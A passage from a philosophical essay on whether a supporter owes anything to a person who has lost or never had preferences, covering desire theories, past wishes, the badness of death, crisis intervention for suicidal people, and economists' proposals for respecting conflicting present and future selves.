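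Chappell agreed that created desires are a real problem, but took them as a reason to reject preference-based theories of well-being altogether. Suppose a child or teenager is so depressed that she temporarily loses all her desires, but she would later recover and flourish. Her death would frustrate no desires, because she has none. She will have desires later only if she lives, and on St. Jules's view the chance to create and satisfy them is no reason to keep her alive. Dying therefore seems no worse for her than recovering. Chappell considered this result disastrous, and it is hard to disagree.

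St. Jules answered that if we count the desires people still have in dreamless sleep, the teenager probably hasn't lost hers. To lose even these implicit desires, she would have to die or suffer severe brain damage. The healthy young woman who appeared afterwards might then be somebody else. In that case the teenager would have died, and the only question left would be whether a new person replaced her. St. Jules added that if the teenager's old desires had caused the later ones to return, we should probably judge her case as we would a machine that destroys people and rebuilds them elsewhere.

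Chappell replied that being the same person doesn't depend only on desires. The teenager would keep her memories and much of her personality. She might even keep her moral beliefs, and so accept that she ought to care about her friends though she would be unable to.

Chappell has the stronger argument about identity. When the teenager recovers, she will remember her childhood and the terrible winter, and her parents won't be meeting a stranger. The suggestion that she has already died also creates a further problem for the neutral view, because if the person who recovers is someone new, neutrality gives nobody a reason to bring about the recovery for that person's sake.

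The two also discussed a young person who actively wants to die. St. Jules thought that keeping her alive against her will would be problematic, and that even insisting that life is better for someone who is indifferent is a little paternalistic. Chappell distinguished acting against people's considered preferences from merely believing that those preferences are bad for them. A bystander who can do nothing can still hope, without overriding anyone's preferences, that the young person gets through it. Chappell also thinks it is sometimes right to act, most obviously for children and people who are temporarily depressed.

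St. Jules (2024), in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, later set out the neutral view more fully, adapting an example of Arneson's. A pill would make Arneson abandon his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking for a life of happily reading about science. He would be better off by every measure of satisfaction. St. Jules thinks the pill would still be worse for him if he would rather not take it. St. Jules argues that judging people's lives by attitudes they don't have imposes our own attitudes on them, and that "we should just listen to theirs" instead.

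This is good advice about Arneson, who can tell us a great deal about what he loves, but it doesn't help with someone who wants nothing. The versions of the view that St. Jules describes don't help either. One counts only desires that exist now, but the teenager has none. Another counts only desires that will exist whatever we choose, but hers will exist only if she lives. A third gives some weight to desires that depend on our choice but denies that creating satisfied ones is a gain, so her future satisfactions give us no reason to save her. The neutral view can therefore explain why her death would be bad for her only if she still has desires of some kind, or if her past ones count.

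### Missing or masked?

In *Parsing the Blues*, a philosophy dissertation on depression, Tully (2018) argues that some people lose every desire without severe brain damage, which St. Jules found very hard to imagine. Depression can take away both people's pleasure in things and their motivation to pursue them, and one loss worsens the other. Someone who no longer enjoys seeing friends expects less from the next visit, so she feels less drawn to it. If this goes on long enough, she may stop wanting to see them at all.

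Usually the loss of preferences is partial. The writer Andrew Solomon, whom Tully quotes, had dreamed all his life of publishing a novel. His first came out to fairly good reviews while he was depressed, and he didn't care. Later even lunch seemed an enormous effort, because he would have to put the food on a plate, cut it up, chew it and swallow it.

Tully illustrates a total loss of desire with the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl's description of certain prisoners in the Nazi concentration camps. One day they would refuse to leave their bunks for roll call. They no longer went to the washroom or bothered about food, and neither threats nor punishments had any effect. Tully infers that they had no desires left.

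On the simplest desire theory, a person's life goes badly when the desires they have at the time are frustrated. These prisoners had no desires to frustrate, so the theory can't explain why they were in a terrible state. It also implies that nothing could have benefited them, since on this theory a benefit is the satisfaction of a desire. Tully finds both results unacceptable and concludes that desire theories of welfare are false.

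A desire theorist could claim only to explain what makes a life go well, and use something else, such as pain, to explain what makes it go badly. Tully thinks this would be strange, because well-being and ill-being are opposites and one would expect their causes to be opposites too. It also wouldn't solve the second problem, since the theorist still couldn't say that anything would be good for the prisoners.

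However, Frankl's description is weaker evidence than Tully needs. A starving man who ignores threats may still want warmth, or everyone to leave him alone. He may refuse to get up because he wants to lie still. As Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies, "he wants nothing" is only one of many explanations that fit what an observer sees.

Yu (2025) defends the desire theory against this kind of objection in *Well‑Being, Depression, and Desire*. Yu argues that the problem arises only in "affectless" depression, where a person feels nothing. Someone in anguish presumably wants the anguish to end, and that desire is unsatisfied. Yu argues that even people who feel nothing plausibly still have desires, in the sense of dispositions to act or feel in certain ways. Depression masks these dispositions, and it is bad for people when their masked desires go unfulfilled.

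Philosophers often explain masking with a glass packed in foam. The glass won't break if you drop it, but it is still fragile, because it would break without the foam. Similarly, if Solomon began to care about his novel again as soon as his depression lifted, it would be natural to say that he had never stopped wanting to be a novelist. Tully also rejects versions of the desire theory that count masked desires, but Yu's description of a case like this seems at least as good as Tully's.

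The idea that illness masks a person's desires without removing them is less convincing if the illness lasts for years and the person recovers with different interests, because the old desires then seem to have gone. It also gives no reason to attribute desires to a patient who will never regain consciousness, since a disposition that nothing can trigger any more is hard to tell from no disposition at all.

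Supporters can also easily impose their own values by appealing to masked desires, because a person who wants nothing won't contradict their claims about what she wants deep down. A supporter can reduce this danger by sticking to desires the person has shown. The teenager's mother may know that her daughter was saving up for a trip and was devoted to her little brother. She has much less basis for saying that her daughter has always, deep down, wanted to study law.

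Sticking to the record, though, limits us to the masked desires of a fifteen-year-old. They may concern her brother and the trip, but probably not the work or the children she might love at forty. If her death were bad only because it frustrated those desires, most of what she stood to lose wouldn't count.

### Wishes that outlive the wisher

If a supporter owes anything to the dead or the permanently unconscious as individuals, it is probably because of what those people used to want. In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen asks whether we should count such past wishes always, never or sometimes, and finds problems with every answer.

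One reason for never counting past wishes is that nobody can fulfil a wish that no longer exists. Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that a wish is fulfilled when the thing wished for happens, which can be after the person has stopped wishing for it. Someone may want now to give money to Oxfam next year, even if by then they have become too selfish to want to. Deathbed wishes would be pointless if a wish could be fulfilled only while someone still held it.

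A father wants his daughters to be happy whether or not he ever finds out that they are, so his wish should have weight beyond the pleasure their happiness gives him. This counts against another reason for denying the dead any claim, which is that fulfilling a wish might matter only for the pleasure of knowing about it. If that were so, many wishes of the living would have no claim either.

Always counting past wishes, and weighing them only by their strength, also has odd results. Rønnow-Rasmussen describes Tom, who has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister once strongly opposed selling but now mildly favors it. Her old preference was stronger than her new one, so by this rule Tom should keep the house, even though that would go against what she wants now for the sake of something she no longer cares about.

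In a harder and more fantastic case, you must choose which of two worlds will go on existing. One contains beings who are having the experiences they want. In the other, everyone has died, but the things they wanted to exist are still there. Preference utilitarianism would require you to choose the world with nobody in it if the wishes of the dead were strong enough. Rønnow-Rasmussen sees no solution that a preference utilitarian could accept.

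In both of these cases, following the past wishes means overriding what a living person wants now. A self with no preferences has no present wishes to override. If Tom's sister had died while she still opposed the sale, keeping the house would go against nobody's wishes, and Tom might well feel he owed it to her. So the usual objection to past wishes is weakest when the person no longer wants anything. This is one difference between a permanently unconscious patient and Rupina, who told her carers she was afraid to die.

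Past wishes also explain why it would be wrong for the friend to read the diaries aloud at the funeral. Doing so might embarrass the woman's family, but most people would think the friend had wronged her too. St. Jules leans towards giving no weight to wishes that nobody holds any more, and would have to explain the wrong to her some other way, perhaps by the promise the friend made or the trust that such promises protect.

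A person has many earlier selves, however, and they may have disagreed, so it is too simple to say that "the earlier self" decides by default. The diarist's death doesn't settle whether the friend should keep the diaries or burn them, and the author in Bricker's example gave up his lifelong wish for fame only as he was dying. Even when nobody is left to object, the supporter still has to weigh what the person wanted at one time against what they wanted at another.

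The claims of the dead have to be limited as well. A man who wanted his house to stand empty for ever shouldn't be able to keep a homeless family out of it two hundred years later, however strongly he felt. It seems reasonable to follow the wishes of the dead about their own bodies, diaries and funerals, and to let the needs of the living outweigh their wishes about other things. This distinction rests on a judgement about what is properly a person's own business, which isn't a fact about anyone's preferences.

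### What does death take away?

If past wishes count, death might be bad because it frustrates them. Bernard Williams suggested something like this. He called a desire "conditional" if it gives no reason to go on living. The wish to scratch an itch is conditional, since losing the itch would do just as well. A "categorical" desire, such as a wish to finish a book or bring up a child, gives a reason to go on living. On this view, death is bad for people because it stops them from getting what they categorically want.

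In the 1992 conference paper *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing*, McMahan considers an objection adapted from Epicurus: death removes desires rather than frustrating them, and a desire that no longer exists can't go unsatisfied. McMahan answers with a case in which the person survives. If someone who longed to finish a book lost the longing one night, that wouldn't be as good for her as finishing it. McMahan argues that if losing a categorical desire is bad for people who live on, it should also be bad when they cease to exist along with it.

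McMahan makes an exception for desires that people would rather not have, because losing such a desire may be better for them than either satisfying or frustrating it. This helps explain the difference between the monk, who wanted to lose his desires, and the teenager, who lost hers to depression.

McMahan nevertheless rejects the view that death is bad only because it frustrates desires. An infant has few desires, all for immediate things such as being held, and presumably has none while it sleeps. On that view, an infant's death might therefore be bad for it if it was awake but not if it was asleep, which is absurd.

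Adults can also lose things they don't yet want. McMahan describes people who agree to have a child only because their partner longs for one, and who remain indifferent however much they think about it. Once the child is born, they come to regard parenthood as more important than anything they did before. If such a person had died a year earlier, he would have lost something very valuable that he had never wanted. McMahan thinks the same is true even of a teenager who is hostile to the concerns of middle age and would rather die young than come to share them.

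Death also prevents people from forming and satisfying new desires, but trying to rescue the desire account by adding this raises a problem. If preventing a desire were bad in itself, never existing would be even worse for a person than dying, since it prevents every desire they would have had. Tomasik remarks that someone who never exists has no wishes to violate. This is plausible, but it doesn't apply to the teenager. She exists, she had wishes until recently, and her death would be a loss to her.

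A desire theorist could count only the future desires of people who already exist. McMahan replies that desires then don't help explain why death is bad. Dying at fifteen is bad because your life won't contain the things you would have been glad of. Missing out on wanting them seems secondary.

This gives a supporter an answer to the original argument. The teenager's parents can ask what she would be glad of once she recovered, so they don't have to choose between her old wishes and their own values. That standard comes from her, though from later in her life.

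The same reasoning would not justify forcing Arneson to take his pill, even though he would be glad of it afterwards, because he objects now, as Faith would object to hers. A teenager who wants nothing has no objection, just as Steven had none to liking the cold. The more completely she has lost her desires, the less there is for her later gladness to override.

McMahan gives each future good a weight that depends, like the weights in Pettigrew's average, on how closely the person now is connected to the person who would enjoy it. He does this because, if only the amount of future good mattered, a newborn's death would be worse for the newborn than a thirty-year-old's death is for the thirty-year-old, and most people don't believe this. In an invented example, an infant who would lose 70 units of good at a weight of 0.1 suffers a loss of 7, and a thirty-year-old who would lose 50 units at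 0.8 suffers a loss of 40.

McMahan also gives weight to desire. Suppose two people die with equally good futures ahead of them and equally strong connections to those futures. One longed for her future, and the other would have come to value hers only later. McMahan thinks the first loses more. On this view, the depressed teenager loses somewhat less by dying than she would if she were full of plans, but she still loses a great deal because she remains closely connected to the woman she would become.

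A permanently unconscious patient has no future in which she will be glad of anything, so continued treatment can't be for the sake of later goods. What she used to want is the best guide her family has.

### Can anything be good for someone who will never want it?

Chappell would go further than McMahan here and measure well-being by something more objective than preferences. Typical candidates are friendship, knowledge and achievement. Such a theory can explain why Frankl's prisoners were badly off, since their lives contained none of these things. But it implies that little can benefit the permanently unconscious patient, because people need to be conscious to have friends or learn anything. Only someone who thinks being alive is good in itself could claim that the ventilator benefits her.

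The monk is a harder case for this approach. If friendship and achievement are good for people whether or not they want them, he is missing a lot, and a supporter might conclude that someone should force him back into ordinary life. Chappell's distinction between judging and acting helps here. A visitor may think the monk is wasting his life and still have no right to interfere, because he chose that life knowing what he would give up.

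Other people would say that the monk is missing nothing. On a view that Lukas Gloor calls tranquilism, a state of mind is ideal if it contains no craving for anything to change. This fits the monk well. But if Tully describes Frankl's prisoners correctly, they had no cravings either, so a tranquilist would have to call their state of mind ideal too. A tranquilist might reply that numbness can hide much misery. That is possible, but it is close to Yu's claim about masked desires and needs the same kind of evidence.

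Finally, one could accept the argument and say that a supporter owes nothing to a self without preferences. This is easy to accept for someone who will never exist. For the depressed teenager, though, it implies that doctors should treat her only for her parents' sake, or because a rule of treating everyone has the best results. Those reasons would usually lead to the right decision. But suppose she is an orphan whom nobody would miss. Her doctor would still have strong reason to treat her, and the obvious reason is that it would be good for her. Even St. Jules, who finds the alternatives to desire theories worse overall, tried to show that his view doesn't have this implication.

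### A wish to die in a crisis

A person in crisis who wants to die has a strong preference, but acting on it would leave her with no preferences at all. If a friend steps in, she may be grateful or angry next year, but she can be neither if nobody does and she dies. The patient Schelling described, who pleaded at night for an end to an unbearable existence, could feel relieved at midday only because nobody had done as he asked.

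Only survivors can later approve of what their friends did or complain about it. This asymmetry makes later approval a biased test of whether friends should intervene, and the direction of the bias depends on what we count. Suppose that friends intervene to save a hundred people, and that a year later eighty are glad and twenty are not. If nobody had intervened and all hundred had died, there would be no thanks and no complaints. Counting only thanks therefore favours intervening by 80 to 0, while counting only complaints favours standing back by 20 to 0.

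A better reason to intervene, which doesn't depend on counting verdicts, is that the eighty would have lost lives they turned out to value. On McMahan's account, this loss is real even though they wanted to die at the time and wouldn't have been alive to regret it. And as with Mr. R.'s ventilator, other people can still help the person if intervening was a mistake, but not if failing to intervene was.

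The strength of this reason depends on how often such wishes pass. Richard Seiden's *Where Are They Now?* (1978) traced 515 people stopped from ending their lives in San Francisco between 1937 and 1971, and found that about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. *Fatal and non-fatal repetition of self-harm* (2002), a review by David Owens, Judith Horrocks and Allan House, found that around 15% of people who had harmed themselves did so again within a year. Between 0.5% and 2% had died by suicide after one year, and more than 5% after nine years.

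These figures are far higher than for the general population, so people who have been through such a crisis need continuing care. But the great majority did not go on to die by suicide. Neither study measured whether people wanted to die. Some of the survivors may have gone on wishing to die, and some people who harm themselves never wanted to die. Still, the figures make it very doubtful that stopping someone merely postpones their suicide.

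A wish to die often rests partly on a prediction, which supporters can question without questioning the person's values. Tully reviews research suggesting that depression distorts how people imagine the future, so they expect things to stay bad and effort to be pointless. In a study by Marchetti and colleagues that Tully cites, hopelessness explained depressive symptoms better than the other thinking patterns the researchers examined. McMahan notes that death prevents a desire from being satisfied only if the desire would otherwise have been satisfied. So a person who is sure that nothing she cares about will ever work out will think she has little to lose. If illness causes that certainty, a friend who thinks she is wrong disagrees with her about a fact, as the bystander does with Mill's man on the unsafe bridge.

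In a crisis, then, a friend has good reason to stay with the person and get emergency or crisis help, even if she objects. This may be soft paternalism, because the crisis may have left her unable to judge her own prospects. The case for it holds whether or not she secretly wants to live, because her wish to die may pass, she may well be glad of her life later, and waiting keeps both possibilities open.

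The same reasoning would justify too much if a supporter could repeat it indefinitely. There is always a chance that someone will feel differently next month, so "wait a little longer" could override any refusal of treatment, including a calm and settled one from a patient who is dying and in pain. Waiting also burdens the person, who has to live through it. The reason to wait is strongest when the wish is new, the distress is acute and help is available. It weakens if the person has had good treatment for years and still says the same thing on calm days. Tully, after considering patients' suffering, prognosis and competence, concludes that letting people with depression choose an assisted death can sometimes be permissible. That claim is much more contested than anything a friend needs to settle in a crisis, and a doctor who accepted it would still have to find out whether a particular patient's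 hopelessness was a symptom that treatment could relieve.

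## Can a supporter help without taking sides?

A friend who steps in during a crisis sides with the person's later self, who may be glad to be alive, and few people would blame her for it. Taking sides is harder to justify when someone is only deciding whether to spend or save a bonus. Several economists and philosophers have tried to show how a supporter could help in such cases without declaring one of the person's preferences the true one.

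### More to choose from

Robert Sugden denies that economists can uncover people's hidden true preferences, but he still thinks people's wants matter. In *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* (2005), he describes going into a shop for a newspaper on a hot day and passing a cabinet of cold, sweet drinks. He is thirsty and buys one, though he normally dislikes sweet drinks and might not have bought it if the shop had put the cans on a lower shelf. His wish for the drink is unstable, but he has thought about it and still values being able to act on such wishes.

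His standard therefore measures how well off people are by their opportunities, so a person is better off with more to choose from, whatever they then choose.

Sugden tests this on a man whose taste for risk depends on his mood. The man can pay £11 for a lottery ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1,000, and can later sell it back for £9. He thinks the ticket is worth more than £11 when he is unhappy and less than £9 when he is happy. If he is unhappy first and happy later, he buys the ticket, sells it and loses £2 for nothing.

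In each mood, the man wants to restrict what he can do in the other. When unhappy, he wants to make the ticket impossible to sell back, and when happy, he wants to make it impossible to buy. A supporter who takes a weighted average of his preferences in the two moods will also favour one of these restrictions, whatever the weights, because in both moods he would rather never have bought the ticket than have lost £2.

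Sugden thinks the man can still reasonably want neither restriction. On his account, the continuing person is whoever acts at each time. The man wanted to buy when he bought and to sell when he sold, so he can regard both decisions as his own and take responsibility for them. An extra option adds value as long as he might want it, but not if it is worse than another option by every preference he might have, such as paying £12 for the same ticket.

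This standard works poorly for people who want fewer options. Sugden accepts that, by his reasoning, a chance to restrict one's own future choices has no value. By that reasoning, the Philippine smokers who locked up their savings until they passed a nicotine test gained nothing from the bank's offer itself.

Christian Schubert, in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015), objected that the standard assumes people will reject any kind of self-constraint. Sugden, in a reply also called *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, conceded that some people do want others to constrain them, for example to help them resist addictive products, and that the standard may need amending for them. He considers them exceptions. He pointed out that markets can't be relied on to help them, because a market that sells ways to constrain oneself will also sell ways to escape those constraints. A person's attempt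 to bind themselves may therefore work only if the law bans some voluntary sales.

In the 2005 paper, Sugden suggests treating a wish the person disowns as if it belonged to somebody else. That would let his standard cover the smokers, but it brings back the original problem. On Sunday morning a drinker may disown the wish for whisky, and on Friday night the same drinker may disown the resolution not to drink. A supporter would have to decide which of the two to treat as the drinker's own.

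The standard may side with the self who acts. Sugden says openly that competitive markets "privilege Doers over Planners", and defends this in *Paternalism and Entrepreneurship* (2018). He imagines planning on a Friday to clean his patio the next day. On Saturday he sees the sunshine and goes to the seaside instead, where a café owner has bought extra crab because she expected people to come on impulse. He is glad that she catered to what he wanted on Saturday rather than to his Friday plan.

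His other, less comfortable illustration is a simple model economy in which everyone starts with one unit of wine and one of money, which stands for everything else they might consume. In the first period, people give money three times as much weight as wine, and expect to keep doing so. In the second, they give wine three times as much weight as money. Without traders, they consume half a unit of each good in each period, as they planned, but the price of wine rises ninefold. Traders who see this coming buy wine early to sell it later. If competition between them evens out the price, Sugden's figures imply that each person drinks a quarter of a unit in the first period and three quarters in the second. Compared with having no traders, this leaves people better off by their second-period preferences but worse off by their first-period preferences.

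The self who acts last prevails only if the earlier choice can be undone, and a self who only makes plans reliably loses. The man with the lottery ticket can undo his purchase for £2, so his later mood prevails. When someone sells a family home on impulse, the earlier self prevails because the sale can't be reversed.

### A bargain with Future Jane

Sometimes a supporter can give both the younger and the older self what they want. Suppose Jane inherits a crate of vintage wine when she is young and would much rather have the money. A relative who expects her tastes to change buys the wine from her cheaply, stores it and sells it back to her years later at a somewhat higher price. She is happy with both deals, and nobody has overruled her. Julian Le Grand adapts this example from Sugden in *Future Imperfect* (2018) and points out that the arrangement works only for things people can store and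 trade, which excludes health.

Le Grand defends some government paternalism. He treats Present Jane, who wants a cigarette, and Future Jane, who may get lung cancer from it, as two people who ought to negotiate. Future Jane can't attend, so he proposes that the government bargain for her. Present Jane probably wouldn't accept a cigarette tax without getting something in return, so the government might borrow money to pay her not to smoke, then recover it by taxing Future Jane. This defence is contractarian, meaning that it justifies a policy by what each person affected would agree to.

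Suppose Present Jane would give up smoking for £2,000 and Future Jane would think it worth £10,000 (ignoring interest). Any payment between those sums leaves both better off by their own standards. This is fairer to Present Jane than a ban, since she gets paid and can refuse.

But the bargain depends on who starts with which rights. Le Grand's version assumes that Present Jane is entitled to smoke unless someone pays her to stop. If Future Jane were entitled to healthy lungs, Present Jane would have to pay for permission to damage them. The government also has to choose the price, and £2,500 and £9,500 divide the gain very differently.

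Future Jane is also in a weaker position than she seems, because she never gets to refuse. If the government pays £5,000 on her behalf and she later thinks quitting was worth only £1,000, she still owes the tax. Her representative may have been guessing or may have disliked smoking.

Le Grand accepts that such policies can privilege one set of preferences, but denies that they do so arbitrarily. He also admits that if Jane is one person throughout her life, paying her to abstain and taxing her later is paternalism, because the government is substituting its judgement for hers. So he can claim to be settling a dispute between two parties only if she counts as two people. Even then, his argument wouldn't justify ordinary tobacco taxes, which give Present Jane no compensation.

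Le Grand's other defence is utilitarian and doesn't require treating the younger and older Jane as two people. If people want the best life overall, and an eighteen-year-old can't imagine being ill at sixty-five, the government may correct her estimate of how bad it would be. He stresses that this won't always favour the older woman, since the pleasure of smoking could outweigh the harm. That is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the older self's interests always prevail. But the government still takes a side in each case, and it has to judge how much Jane stands to gain or lose at each age.

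### Respecting choices and preferences together

Grill doesn't try to avoid taking sides. On Grill's view, choices and preferences both deserve respect, so a supporter who overrides either one loses something, even when overriding it is right.

Suppose a vegetarian picks up a beef wrap by mistake in a cafeteria. A colleague has good reason to stop him from eating it, but replacing it on his tray with a hummus wrap would still be slightly disrespectful. If he had picked one of two identical hummus wraps, swapping it for the other would be rude even though it would frustrate no preference. Grill concludes that choices count in their own right. Preferences also count in their own right. A hiker who has to borrow a jacket doesn't choose which one her friends lend her, but if she always prefers fashionable jackets to windproof ones, they have some reason to lend her the fashionable one.

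When preferences conflict, Grill weighs them by what the person would sacrifice for each. Someone who would pay $5 to eat a cake and $7 to keep it has a net preference of $2 for keeping it. However, strong preferences can rest on mistakes. In Grill's version of Mill's unsafe bridge example, the man is crossing to save his family, who are in fact beyond help. Going by his strongest wish, others should let him cross. Grill therefore gives extra weight to the wishes that could all be satisfied together in the actual world, discarding as few and as weak ones as possible. The man can't save his family, so that wish is discarded and his wish to survive remains.

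With this method, the supporter still has to decide which wishes the world can satisfy. Grill applies the method to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who needs blood and who hopes to live for ever in a paradise on earth. Grill thinks this hope can't be fulfilled, so it doesn't count, and the wish to recover may then outweigh the wish to refuse blood. That gives the doctors some reason to transfuse, though the patient's choice and other preferences still count against it. The patient would say the doctors are wrong about whether the hope can be fulfilled.

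The result also depends on when a person is asked, since a smoker might pay more for a cigarette tonight than he would pay on Sunday to be rid of the habit. Grill notes in passing that respect concerns past and present preferences, while concern for well-being covers a whole life. If so, Future Jane's preferences would have no claim to respect yet, and anyone acting for her would have to appeal to her welfare.

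Grill doubts there is any principled way to balance the three things a supporter should respect: a person's choices, actual preferences, and informed and coherent preferences. A friend holding the smoker's cigarettes still has to hand them over or keep them, but pluralism could change how she does it. If she keeps them, she owes him an explanation, and perhaps an apology, which she might not think to offer if she believed she was only obeying his true self.

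Grill also replies to Sugden, who argues that most people naturally identify with the self who acts. To identify with that self, a person must reflect on who they are, and Grill asks why a reflective person who knows that many choices rest on mistakes would endorse all of those choices and none of their unfulfilled preferences. Sugden could answer that valuing the freedom to choose doesn't require endorsing each choice. A man can be glad he was free to buy the sweet drink and still regret drinking it. This answer seems right about the drink, but it is less convincing for a man who regrets most of what he does.

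### Asking and informing

Asking the person how they want others to handle the conflict is often the best thing a supporter can do, especially when the conflict keeps coming back. But a drinker may give one answer on Sunday and another on Friday, and the supporter then has to decide which to follow.

Active choice, which requires people to decide for themselves instead of giving them a default, has the same weakness. An employer that makes new staff tick "yes" or "no" to a pension no longer picks a plan for them, but it still decides when they must answer. Someone who fills in the form on the first day, with rent due on Friday, may answer differently after a pay rise. Active choice also forces a decision on people who, like Sunstein's patient Thomas, have no firm view.

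Giving information seems more neutral still. Le Grand thinks that if Jane has only underestimated the risks of smoking, the government should tell her the facts and let her decide. He thinks even extreme opponents of paternalism would accept this. Information works well for factual mistakes, but it won't help Jane much if her trouble is that she can't imagine being sixty-five.

Supporters also choose which facts to mention and when, and this can favor one preference over another. For example, a smoker sees the picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet just as he is about to light up, which supports his preference to quit. Packets of nicotine gum don't carry reminders of the pleasures of smoking, which would support his preference to continue.

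### Making people wait

Waiting periods leave every option open but put some time between learning about a choice and making it. Governments impose them on people who want to buy guns, marry, divorce or have an abortion.

*Waiting to Choose* (Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, 2016) reports a field experiment with 258 customers of a small grocery shop in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Each customer got a coupon for one bag of flour, a staple food there. The coupon gained a bag for each day the customer kept it, up to five. Some customers could use it at once. Others, chosen at random, had to wait a day before the same schedule began. Of those who could use it at once, 25% took the single bag at the first opportunity, compared with 9% of those who had to wait.

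The difference is large, but the wait may not explain all of it. Customers in the first group were already in the shop, while those in the second had to come back even for one bag. Some in the first group may also have doubted that the shop would honour the coupon later. Among customers who passed up the single bag, those who had faced the compulsory wait redeemed their coupons about 0.7 days sooner than those who had not. Imas and colleagues attribute this to selection, since anyone who resisted flour on the spot was probably unusually patient.

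Two more controlled experiments support this finding. In the first, 122 online workers split as many as 40 dull tasks between two one-hour periods for a fixed payment of $20. Putting tasks off usually meant having to do more of them. Workers who chose as soon as they heard the terms put an average of about 30 tasks in the first period, while those who had to wait an hour after hearing the terms put about 35 there. The second, a laboratory version with 72 people who could not consult anyone, found a similar effect.

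Another group of online workers chose immediately, but for two periods that started an hour later. This delay raised the first-period figure by only about one task, which could be chance. If the pull of the present were the whole problem, the delay should have helped as much as waiting to choose did. Having time to think about the choice apparently helped more than delaying its consequences.

So a delay probably does help the calm self. For the online workers, this is hard to object to, because few people want to do extra dull work for the same money. But a flour customer whose children are hungry has a good reason to take one bag today, which the waiting period made impossible. Delays also hold up people who have already thought about their choice for weeks, as Grossmann (2025) observes in *Paternalism and Deliberation*.

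Grossmann studied why a supporter might impose a waiting period. In a survey, 2,702 Americans made rules for a stranger who could open up to 25 boxes. Each box held $20, but one randomly chosen box would wipe out all the winnings if opened. All respondents could cap the number of boxes the stranger opened. In one version, they could also make the stranger wait a day before deciding, and 38.7% did so.

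About 65% of supporters set a cap when they could also impose a wait, compared with 68% when they couldn't, and the average cap was about the same. This suggests that supporters didn't generally see waiting as a gentler substitute for a cap. With both tools available, 78% restricted the stranger in some way.

On average, supporters thought the stranger should open 9.6 boxes. They expected about 12 from someone who chose at once and about 11 from someone who had a day to think. So they expected reflection to bring the stranger closer to their own ideal, though Grossmann can't tell whether this was why some of them imposed the wait. It isn't obvious that the stranger needed correcting. Opening 12 or 13 boxes earns the most on average, about $125, and whether to give up some of that for safety is a matter of taste.

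### Keeping the way back open

When in doubt, a supporter can choose a step that can be undone. The friend with the diaries can seal them in a box instead of burning them, since she can still burn them next year. This is good advice when a mistake would be grave, and it is part of the case for keeping Mr. R. on his ventilator while his doctors talk to him.

Always preferring the reversible step isn't neutral either. A friend who follows that rule will never burn the diaries, however often the woman asks. People may also never reverse a reversible step, as when someone means to leave a pension scheme but never fills in the form. Postponing a decision can be as final as refusing. Grossmann's paper opens with Fontenelle's story about Leibniz, who considered marriage at fifty. The other person asked for time to think, which gave Leibniz time to think too, and he stayed single for life.

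Supporters in Grossmann's survey didn't seem very reassured when a choice could be reversed. In another version of the task, the stranger chose at once but could revise the decision the next day. Supporters set an average cap of 17.3 boxes, almost the same as the cap for a stranger who had to choose on the spot.

Delay and reversibility can serve either self, depending on which choices a supporter delays or makes reversible. Suppose a betting site lets customers lower their spending limit immediately but makes them wait a day to raise it. Customers can still set any limit and change it later, but the rule helps the cautious self. If the site delayed reductions instead of increases, the rule would help the self who wants to keep betting. Delaying both by a day would treat the two selves alike, but it would favour whichever limit the customer already had.
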